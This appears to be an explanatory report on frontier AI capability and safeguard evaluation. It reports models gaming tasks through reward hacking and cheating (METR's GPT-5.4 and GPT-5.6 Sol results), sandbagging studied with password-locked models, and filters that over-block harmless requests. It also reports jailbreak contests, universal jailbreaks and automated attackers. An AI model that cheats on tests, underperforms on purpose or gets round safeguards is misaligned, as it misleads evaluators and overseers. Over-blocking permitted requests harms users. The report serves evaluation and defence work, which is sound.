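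These answers are guesses about how the participants would have done without the model, whereas a control group would have provided actual results. Hong and colleagues' trial gives a reason to be wary of such guesses. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Experts may well judge their own work better than novices do, and 13 out of 16 is a large majority, but that count doesn't measure the size of the uplift.

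No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility, so completing the task meant producing a plan that the graders rated as mostly unworkable. The participants were saying that they couldn't have done that within 16 hours.

The graders estimated that someone without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce Mythos 5.2's reports, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison is useful because graders who overestimate would probably do so for both models. But the estimates measure how much work is in a report, and some of that work may be worth little. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

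A control group would have helped, but splitting sixteen people evenly leaves only eight in each group. If nobody without the model succeeded, at least four people with it would have to succeed for the difference to be significant in a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. If success meant producing a feasible plan, both groups might well score zero. The comparison would need to use the grades themselves or include many more experts.

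The low feasibility scores suggest that the model can't yet replace a rare specialist, and they are better evidence on this than the participants' opinions. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2, but complains that it is unclear what higher number would have changed the decision. Gekker and colleagues recommend agreeing on a threshold in advance, which would have made this clear.

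### Ruling a capability in or out

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws in one early evaluation, but 71% on the first attempt with a better harness.

A failure never proves inability, but some failures are much better evidence than others, depending on how the task relates to the harm. Suppose that a harmful project has several steps, and one of them is answering basic questions about virology. A textbook can also answer such questions, so passing a test of this step is little evidence that a model can do the rest of the project.

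Failing it is more informative. If the project requires the step, a model working alone can't complete the project more often than it completes the step:

P(whole project) ≤ P(necessary step)

A model that can't answer the basic questions is very unlikely to design experiments that depend on knowing the answers. Failing an easy test therefore suggests that a model can't do the harder work, but passing it isn't enough to show that the model can.

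The inference holds only if the step is necessary, and often there is a way round it. An attacker who can't find a new security flaw, for example, may use an old one. When a person is using the model, that person must also be unable to supply the missing step. A model's poor laboratory advice is an obstacle for a novice but hardly matters to a trained virologist. Testers must also rule out refusals, poor tools and sandbagging as causes of the model's failure.

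For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers need only get more out of a model than any attacker could. They think current evaluations fall short of this standard, and that matching a determined state attacker would be especially hard. The standard is higher for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

To show that a model has a capability, testers need a task at least as hard as the real one. If a model can take over a practice network with defences as good as a real company's, it can probably take over some real companies' networks. Failing that test would prove little, since many real networks have worse defences. Gekker and colleagues generally prefer a set of tests that vary in difficulty and overlap enough that one lucky pass or unlucky failure doesn't decide the result.

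Developers can also use easy tests as an early warning of when to start running harder ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the easier ability appears well before the dangerous one, in an earlier model.

### When a test is saturated

As on the influence-campaign test, models are close to the maximum score on an Anthropic test in which they look for 1,829 software vulnerabilities that are already public. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The score rose by only 8.3 points, but the share of vulnerabilities missed fell by nearly half, from 18.7% to 10.4%. The next model can gain at most another 10.4 points, however much better it is.

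Searching for unknown flaws has no such fixed maximum. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on measures of vulnerability discovery, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. This comparison involves a different model and a less standardised task, but it suggests how much improvement a test could miss when scores are already near the maximum.

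The highest possible score on a test can be below 100% because some tasks are impossible. Thezvi notes that Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks (39%) in a hacking test called ExploitGym, and that not all of the tasks are solvable. How much higher a model could score depends on how many of the remaining tasks are impossible.

If the danger threshold lies below a saturated test's ceiling, the test can still show whether a model can do harm. Otherwise, testers need a harder test.

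Gekker and colleagues advise estimating, before building a set of tests, how long it will stay useful. Uplift studies take months, so they can also be out of date by the time they finish. OpenAI released GPT-5 while Hong and colleagues' trial was still running. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run new trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. But new models all get nearly the same score on a saturated benchmark, so it can't help predict which of them will give people more uplift.

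## Drawing out a model's full ability

Even a well-chosen task can make a model look weaker than it is if the tester sets it up badly. To find out the most a model can do, the tester has to do some of what a determined user would do, such as finding better tools or trying again. Much of this work, called elicitation, involves finding and fixing problems in the setup.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative range of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking a model to translate like a professional is a reasonable prompt, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. A tester who doesn't know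 any prompt that works won't see the capability, even if the model possesses it.

### The procedure

Suppose a model has failed to retrieve the hidden file from the practice network. The tester first rules out refusal as the cause by using a helpful-only version. Without one, the tester may be able to remove the refusals by *fine-tuning* the model (training it further on a fairly small set of examples). Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a little fine-tuning undid a model's safety training.

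Testers next choose the harness and tools. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this on a small "dev set" of tasks before it runs the real test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff choose among harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code, then fix "spurious failures", which have little to do with the model's ability. It makes sense to keep the dev set separate, because a harness adjusted to the test tasks might work unusually well on those tasks and nowhere else.

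METR then runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, with a cap on tokens and time.

Afterwards the tester reads transcripts to find out what went wrong. Perhaps the model found a password on the third machine, but the harness had deleted that part of the conversation by the time the model needed it. The tester can fix the harness and run the test again. If the model never worked out how the machines were connected, a better harness is less likely to help, and the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. The prompt may also have caused the failure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* warns that small differences in wording can change scores a lot, and recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task.

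Finally, the tester needs a rule for when to stop, because there is always another harness to try, and a developer who wants a low score could stop as soon as they get one. One possible rule is to stop when two successive doublings of the budget and one newly built harness have produced no new successes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes work on a similar idea, "minimum informative budgets". The institute checks whether a larger budget still lets the model solve harder tasks. If the money runs out while larger budgets are still having this effect, the tester should say so in the report.

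### Checking the method on hidden abilities

When a model still scores badly after elicitation, the tester can't be sure whether it lacks the ability or the elicitation failed to bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by making models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained each *password-locked model* to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

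Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains little information. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked performance in others, even when the researchers had locked the subjects with different passwords.

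Poor demonstrations worked much less well. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own performance with the password, and more examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem is worse for models that surpass people at a task, because nobody can write a demonstration as good as the model's best work.

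A tester who can recognise good answers but can't produce them can use *reinforcement learning* instead. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It worked less well on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because there were few correct answers to reinforce.

Later work has made progress on recovering hidden performance without good demonstrations. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a study that recovered almost all of it with help from only a weak model. The researchers trained the model being tested on the weak model's annotated work, then used the weak model to score attempts during reinforcement learning.

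*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports another method, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs instead of retraining it. The method matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. On three locked models released by other researchers, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the hidden performance. But when the task was writing code, it was unreliable on a general reasoning model and made that model's output less fluent.

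All these successes may be partly due to the locks being easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or their reasoning about the situation. Fine-tuning is clearly good at recovering abilities deliberately hidden behind a simple condition, but there is much less evidence about abilities hidden in other ways.

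### More tokens and a better memory

A model can also fail a long task because it runs out of its token budget. Older models soon got stuck, so testers lost little by stopping them early. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers work with the security company Irregular, reports that this has changed since November 2025. Recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

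A larger token budget can greatly improve performance on a *cyber range*, a practice network on which a model attempts a long attack. OpenAI cites a UK AISI evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. UK AISI saw the same pattern with Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, and expects that the model would have improved further with more than 100 million tokens.

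Such a score is only a lower bound, because the tester doesn't know where performance would level off.

The success rate may not level off at any token budget the tester can afford. On UK AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, the institute describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. At that rate, the next five points would take a budget of 100 million tokens, and the five after that 200 million. At some point the tester has to ask whether the actor in the threat model would keep spending more.

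Many actors could afford the budgets that UK AISI tried. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because testers need many tasks and several runs of each.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI found that tasks that take a person ten times as long need roughly five to ten times as many tokens. (Its round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one seem to imply a steeper rise.) One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

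When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the strongest models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models benefited more than older ones, and the estimated rate of progress across the past year's models was about 60% higher at the larger budget. A tester who keeps using an old limit may therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how quickly they are improving.

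Extra tokens don't improve performance on every task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Performance on difficult mathematics and command-line tasks kept improving well beyond the usual token budgets, but on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

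McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers in a run, and in one condition the models learned after each submission whether it was correct. This feedback is realistic for some hacking tasks, because an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but less so for a hard science question, where a user may be unable to check the answer. A score obtained with this feedback isn't a lower bound on what the model can do without it.

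To use a large budget, a model needs a way to keep track of a long task, because it can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. With *compaction*, the harness replaces earlier parts of the work with a summary when the window fills up. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks with compaction, so a tester who didn't use it would have underestimated the model.

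### What a success costs

A low success rate may not protect anyone if attempts are cheap. *Cost per success* is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, then:

expected cost per success = c / p

Suppose a tester measures a model's success at breaking into a practice network under four token limits. The numbers are invented.

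| Token limit | Average cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| 10 million | $5 | 2% | $250 |
| 50 million | $20 | 5% | $400 |
| 200 million | $60 | 6% | $1,000 |

A 2% success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. At the 10-million limit, a criminal could make 100 attempts for $500. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This would be a very good investment if a break-in earned $10,000. If each attempt cost $5,000 instead, a success would cost $250,000 on average, and the same 2% rate would be much less worrying.

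UK AISI proposes using the token budget with the lowest cost per success, to avoid paying for unproductive tokens. In the example, that budget is 10 million tokens. This is sensible if the attacker can retry freely, but the budget is too small if one failure alerts the defenders. An attacker with only one attempt would pay for the 200-million-token limit to raise the chance of success from 2% to 6%.

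The 87% also depends on how failures are spread across networks. The model might have a 2% chance against every network, or it might always break into one network in fifty and never into the others. Both give an average of 2%, but in the second case retrying against the same network doesn't change the result. Real results can combine both patterns. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Testers should therefore report success rates for individual tasks as well as the average.

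### Comparing models fairly

Using the best harness for each model makes the models harder to compare, since one may score higher only because somebody spent longer on its harness. For a controlled comparison, OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one shared harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance.

The two kinds of test can rank models differently. Suppose Model A scores 40% and Model B scores 50% on a shared harness, but A scores 80% and B scores 60% when each uses its best harness. B is the better choice for someone who will use the shared harness, but A is the greater concern for misuse, and its 40% score would be a poor measure of that risk.

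METR's *time horizon* is a well-known measure designed for comparison. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as:

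P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b · ln t))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The predicted success rate is 50% when a = b · ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). If b is 1 and the model has a 50% horizon of two hours, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate applies to METR's tasks, so it doesn't show that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs. Those tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who already knows it.

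METR keeps the procedure the same within each batch of estimates. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models under the new set-up. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. If METR had tested only new models on the new set-up, it would have been unclear how much of any difference between old and new models came from the change in method.

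The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

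The measure also needs tasks that are long enough for the best models. By May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update added much longer, more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. A long horizon on automatically scored tasks may therefore not carry over to work that requires judgement. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

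### Refusals, known answers, broken tasks and shortcuts

Even with a good harness and a large budget, a score can be wrong because of what happened in individual trials. (Sandbagging is another possible cause, but it needs different checks.)

**Refusals** can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose it succeeds in 30 trials out of 100 and refuses in 40. Its score is 30%, but it succeeded in 50% of the trials it attempted. The 50% may overstate its ability, because the model may have refused the most harmful tasks, which may also be the hardest. If possible, the tester should rerun the refused trials with a helpful-only version.

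**Contamination** makes a model look more able than it is, because the answers were in its training data or it can find them online. Besides using private or newly written tasks, OpenAI recommends checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before it starts solving it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some of the test questions and keeping the rest hidden. If a model does much better on the published questions than on hidden ones of the same difficulty, it has probably memorised some answers.

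**Broken tasks** often make models look less able, because nobody can solve a task with a missing file or satisfy a requirement left out of the instructions. The answer key can also be wrong. Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Other faults raise scores, as when the tester accidentally leaves the answer in a file the model can open.

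Testers can check a task by having a skilled person do it with the same instructions and tools as the model. They should also look closely at any task that every model fails. METR dropped some flawed tasks when it updated its suite in January, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*.

**Reward hacking** makes a model look more able than it is, because the model gets credit through an unintended shortcut. (Whether the model should have taken the shortcut is a question for a propensity evaluation.) METR searches transcripts for possible cases by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people then review the flagged runs. GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours after METR removed the successes that came from reward hacking.

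When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness. METR (2026) calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
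| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure could make the 11.3-hour figure too low. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting those runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

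The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That is reasonable evidence, but less direct than a successful test would have been.

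## Testing whether safeguards hold

When a capability evaluation finds that a model could help someone do serious harm, the developer needs evidence that its safeguards will prevent this. A claim like "our safeguards are strong" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who the attackers are or what they want. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for making and testing a more specific claim.

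### From a requirement to a judgement

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. If a usage policy forbids customers to use the model for cyberattacks, for example, UK AISI suggests turning that rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The requirement should also specify which attackers the developer has in mind. In a 2025 document, Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks that extract detailed, accurate answers to most of the questions in a dangerous field. Under a requirement focused on these, a jailbreak that yields only one answer matters much less.

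The developer then lists its safeguards, which UK AISI sorts into three kinds. *System safeguards*, such as trained refusals and filters, stop people who can use the model from getting harmful help. *Access safeguards*, such as identity checks and account bans, keep dangerous people from using it at all. *Maintenance safeguards* keep the others effective. For example, the developer might pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, then update its filters in response. The scheme does not cover protecting the model from theft.

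The next step is to gather evidence, some of it from *red-teaming*, in which people or programs attack the safeguards, and some from running the safeguards on an existing set of harmful requests. UK AISI wants outsiders either to collect evidence themselves or to assess what the developer collected. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, warns that today's evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave out some others, including access controls and monitoring after release. A developer could therefore have tested its filter against thousands of attacks without knowing how quickly a banned user can open a new account.

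The fourth step is to plan repeat tests, because people keep finding new jailbreaks and developers keep changing their safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a refusal tracker on which models' scores change from day to day. SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers are modifying their models' safeguards.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why. UK AISI recommends showing this justification to outsiders who can criticise it, and publishing a version with the sensitive details removed. The GovAI report adds that developers should make this judgement for each major way they offer a model, since its safeguards may differ between platforms.

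### Coverage and robustness

A safeguard has good *coverage* if it catches plain harmful requests, and good *robustness* if it still works when someone tries to defeat it. For example, a spam filter that catches every familiar scam can still miss one that a scammer has rewritten to get through.

Anthropic tested both properties for the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1. The safeguards work in two stages. A small detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. That model takes the probe's result into account when deciding whether to block the conversation.

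To measure coverage, Anthropic calculated *recall*, the share of harmful examples that the filters flagged, across its categories of harmful cyber use. Fable 5.1's filters flagged every harmful example. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for security flaws, which is mostly useful to defenders, but not compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Anthropic therefore also tested whether filters allowed the source-code requests and blocked the compiled-program requests. Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards did not catch all of the compiled-program requests.

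To test robustness, Anthropic had a helpful-only model act as a human attacker. The attacker model could call the protected model up to 400 times, was told when the filters blocked it, and could return to an earlier point and try something else. Each task took place in a sealed-off environment and had a goal that a program could check, such as encrypting a victim's files in a mock ransomware attack. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

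The comparison is with Fable 5, so how reassuring it is depends on how robust Fable 5 was. It also holds the attacker fixed, but the model behind the filters has become better at hacking, so even if the same number of attacks get through, each may now do more damage.

### Which attacker the test represents

Safeguard tests differ in the kind of attacker they resemble.

| Method | Attacker it resembles | Main weakness |
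|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attack prompts | someone who copies a known trick and doesn't adapt it | developers can train against it |
| Automated attacker | someone patient who varies and retries known methods | may miss a new kind of attack |
| Hired experts | a skilled attacker with days or weeks | few people and limited hours |
| Bounty | specialists who expect to succeed | hard to tell how much effort people made |
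| Public contest | a large crowd of mixed ability | the average hides the best attackers |

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues) uses a fixed set of 1,010 expert-written attack prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. A fixed set is inexpensive to run and gives every model the same test. But 500 of the prompts are public, and a developer could train a model to refuse those without making it much harder to attack in other ways. A bad score is therefore stronger evidence that safeguards fail than a good score is that they hold.

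Automated attackers can try far more variations. The nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them against four leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), an attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

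| Model (July 2026) | From random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. A tester who used only random attacks would have badly underestimated what an expert could do. The $14,200 is a lower limit because the search never found anything. It applies only to combinations of known techniques, so someone with a new technique might succeed for less.

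Models from different developers vary in their robustness to jailbreaks much more than their capabilities would suggest. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes most of the improvement in robustness to targeted work, such as separate filters and extra training. More capable models tend to be only slightly more robust.

Hired experts can invent attacks, but they have limited time. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside companies that tested Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours of work, or about two working weeks for one person. This is a reasonable approximation of the effort a skilled criminal with other demands on their time might make, but not of what a state could do by assigning a team for a year.

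A bounty pays people only if they succeed, which attracts specialists and gives them a reason to keep trying. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, participants needed a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. VentureBeat reports that nobody managed it. A participant who got nine answers would have failed, although nine answers could be very useful to an attacker, so a bounty should also report partial successes.

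### When a break counts

An attack that gets past a safeguard does no harm if the answer is useless. The model might agree to help and then produce nonsense, or it might explain something found in standard textbooks. Testers therefore have to check how useful the answer is as well as whether the model refused.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the same model would give without safeguards). Knight and colleagues attach four to seven yes-or-no questions to each of their prompts, so that a judge has to look for specific content. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 covering 7,826 harmful aims. The researchers had every apparent success judged a second time, because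 even a small rate of wrong verdicts can produce many false successes over hundreds of thousands of attempts.

People can also disagree about what counts as a break. Trajectory Labs had to reproduce working attacks on publicly known software flaws, and reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows. In one session, the model had found and fixed the flaw. Of the other ten, six produced no working attack, and four produced one only because a weaker model supplied the crucial steps.

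Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, and Anthropic is right not to count these sessions as serious failures. But the testers could have checked this prediction by giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same hours of expert effort without Fable 5.1. Without that comparison, the four sessions show that someone with access to both models ended up with a working attack, but not how much Fable 5.1 contributed to it.

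The other outside tests of Fable 5.1 gave clearer results. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on real attack techniques. The attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and for two of 100 *dual-use* questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses.

### Many attempts

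An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break in k attempts is:

P(at least one break) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes results from a contest that the company ran in November 2026. Participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, counting each message as an attempt, and 157,308 of them (2.8%) succeeded. Among the 24 ranked models, the rate ran from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The formula turns these rates into very different prospects for an attacker:

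| Break rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (hardest model) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.8% (all attempts) | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 11.4% (easiest model) | 70% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Attempts are rarely independent, so the formula is only approximate. If it held exactly, an attacker who sent 1,000 messages would probably succeed against even the most resistant model. In the Claude Opus 5 test of hidden malicious instructions, the success rate was 0.56%. At that rate, 200 independent attempts per scenario should have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, if all were equally hard. They did so in only 13, evidently because some scenarios were much easier than others and the successes were concentrated in those.

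Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. Only 1,179 of the contest's 4,508 participants (26%) got a break, although participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have got at least one break. Some of the unsuccessful participants may have sent very few messages, but differences in skill probably explain much of the gap. The successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, perhaps because someone who finds a working method can reuse it.

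So the formula tends to overestimate the chance that a randomly chosen attacker succeeds and underestimate the chance that a skilled one does. It also ignores that an attacker who finds out why one attempt failed may do better on the next. Account bans lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting k. A 0.3% break rate protects much better if the developer bans people after ten suspicious messages than if it lets them continue indefinitely.

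Comparing break rates across contests is also risky. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or 3.4%. The fall to 2.8% doesn't show that safeguards improved by a fifth, because the models, targets and participants had all changed. Rates from one contest are better for comparing models, provided participants put similar effort into attacking each one.

Gray Swan tests weapons safeguards separately, using private attack prompts. On a single attempt, attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, so the single-attempt figures understate the danger from a persistent attacker.

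### Harmless requests that get blocked

A filter that blocked everything would have perfect coverage and robustness, so a safeguard evaluation also has to measure how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Even a small error rate can produce many of these *false blocks*, because nearly all requests are harmless.

Suppose that a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one blocked request in a hundred is harmful. In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful:

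share of blocks that are correct = recall · b / (recall · b + false-block rate · (1 − b))

Adding a second stage can greatly reduce the number of false blocks. If a slower, more thorough filter checked those 10,098 requests, kept all the harmful ones blocked and released 90% of the others, only about 1,000 false blocks would remain. Running that filter on all million requests would take far more compute, which is a reason for a design like Fable 5.1's.

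Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but somewhat resemble harmful ones. It sorts cyber requests into four classes: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual uses, such as developing attacks on software flaws; low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems; and benign uses, such as fixing known flaws. Anthropic designed Fable 5's filters to block the first two classes entirely. Because of the safety margin, they also blocked a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones.

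Anthropic later reduced the number of blocks. According to Help Net Security, early testing of Fable 5.2 recorded about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. This is a large improvement for users if most of the missing blocks were false, as the base-rate example suggests. In that example, a 55% fall would remove about 5,550 blocks, of which at most 99 could be correct.

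For the same reason, the 55% figure is almost no evidence of whether the filter still stops harmful requests. In the example, a filter that no longer caught any of them would make only 99 fewer blocks out of more than 10,000, too small a change to notice in the total. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but only a separate attack test can support that claim.

Testers also need to check which safeguards were running when they compare rates of wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through its API and 0.34% on its chat site. It ran these tests without the extra filters, so the figures measure only how often the model itself refuses. They are consistent with users' complaints about blocked questions, since the filters could have blocked them.

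Making a model safer can make it less useful, but the size of this trade-off varies between models. Knight and colleagues gave each attack prompt a harmless counterpart and scored models on both, from 0 to 100. Among the older models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for risk and 22 for refusing harmless requests. OpenAI's o1 scored 22 for risk but only 5 for refusing harmless requests. DeepSeek-R1 refused almost no harmless requests, but its risk score was 78.

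### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, disputed how serious this was. It said the vulnerabilities the model had identified were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling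 a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard no developer could meet.

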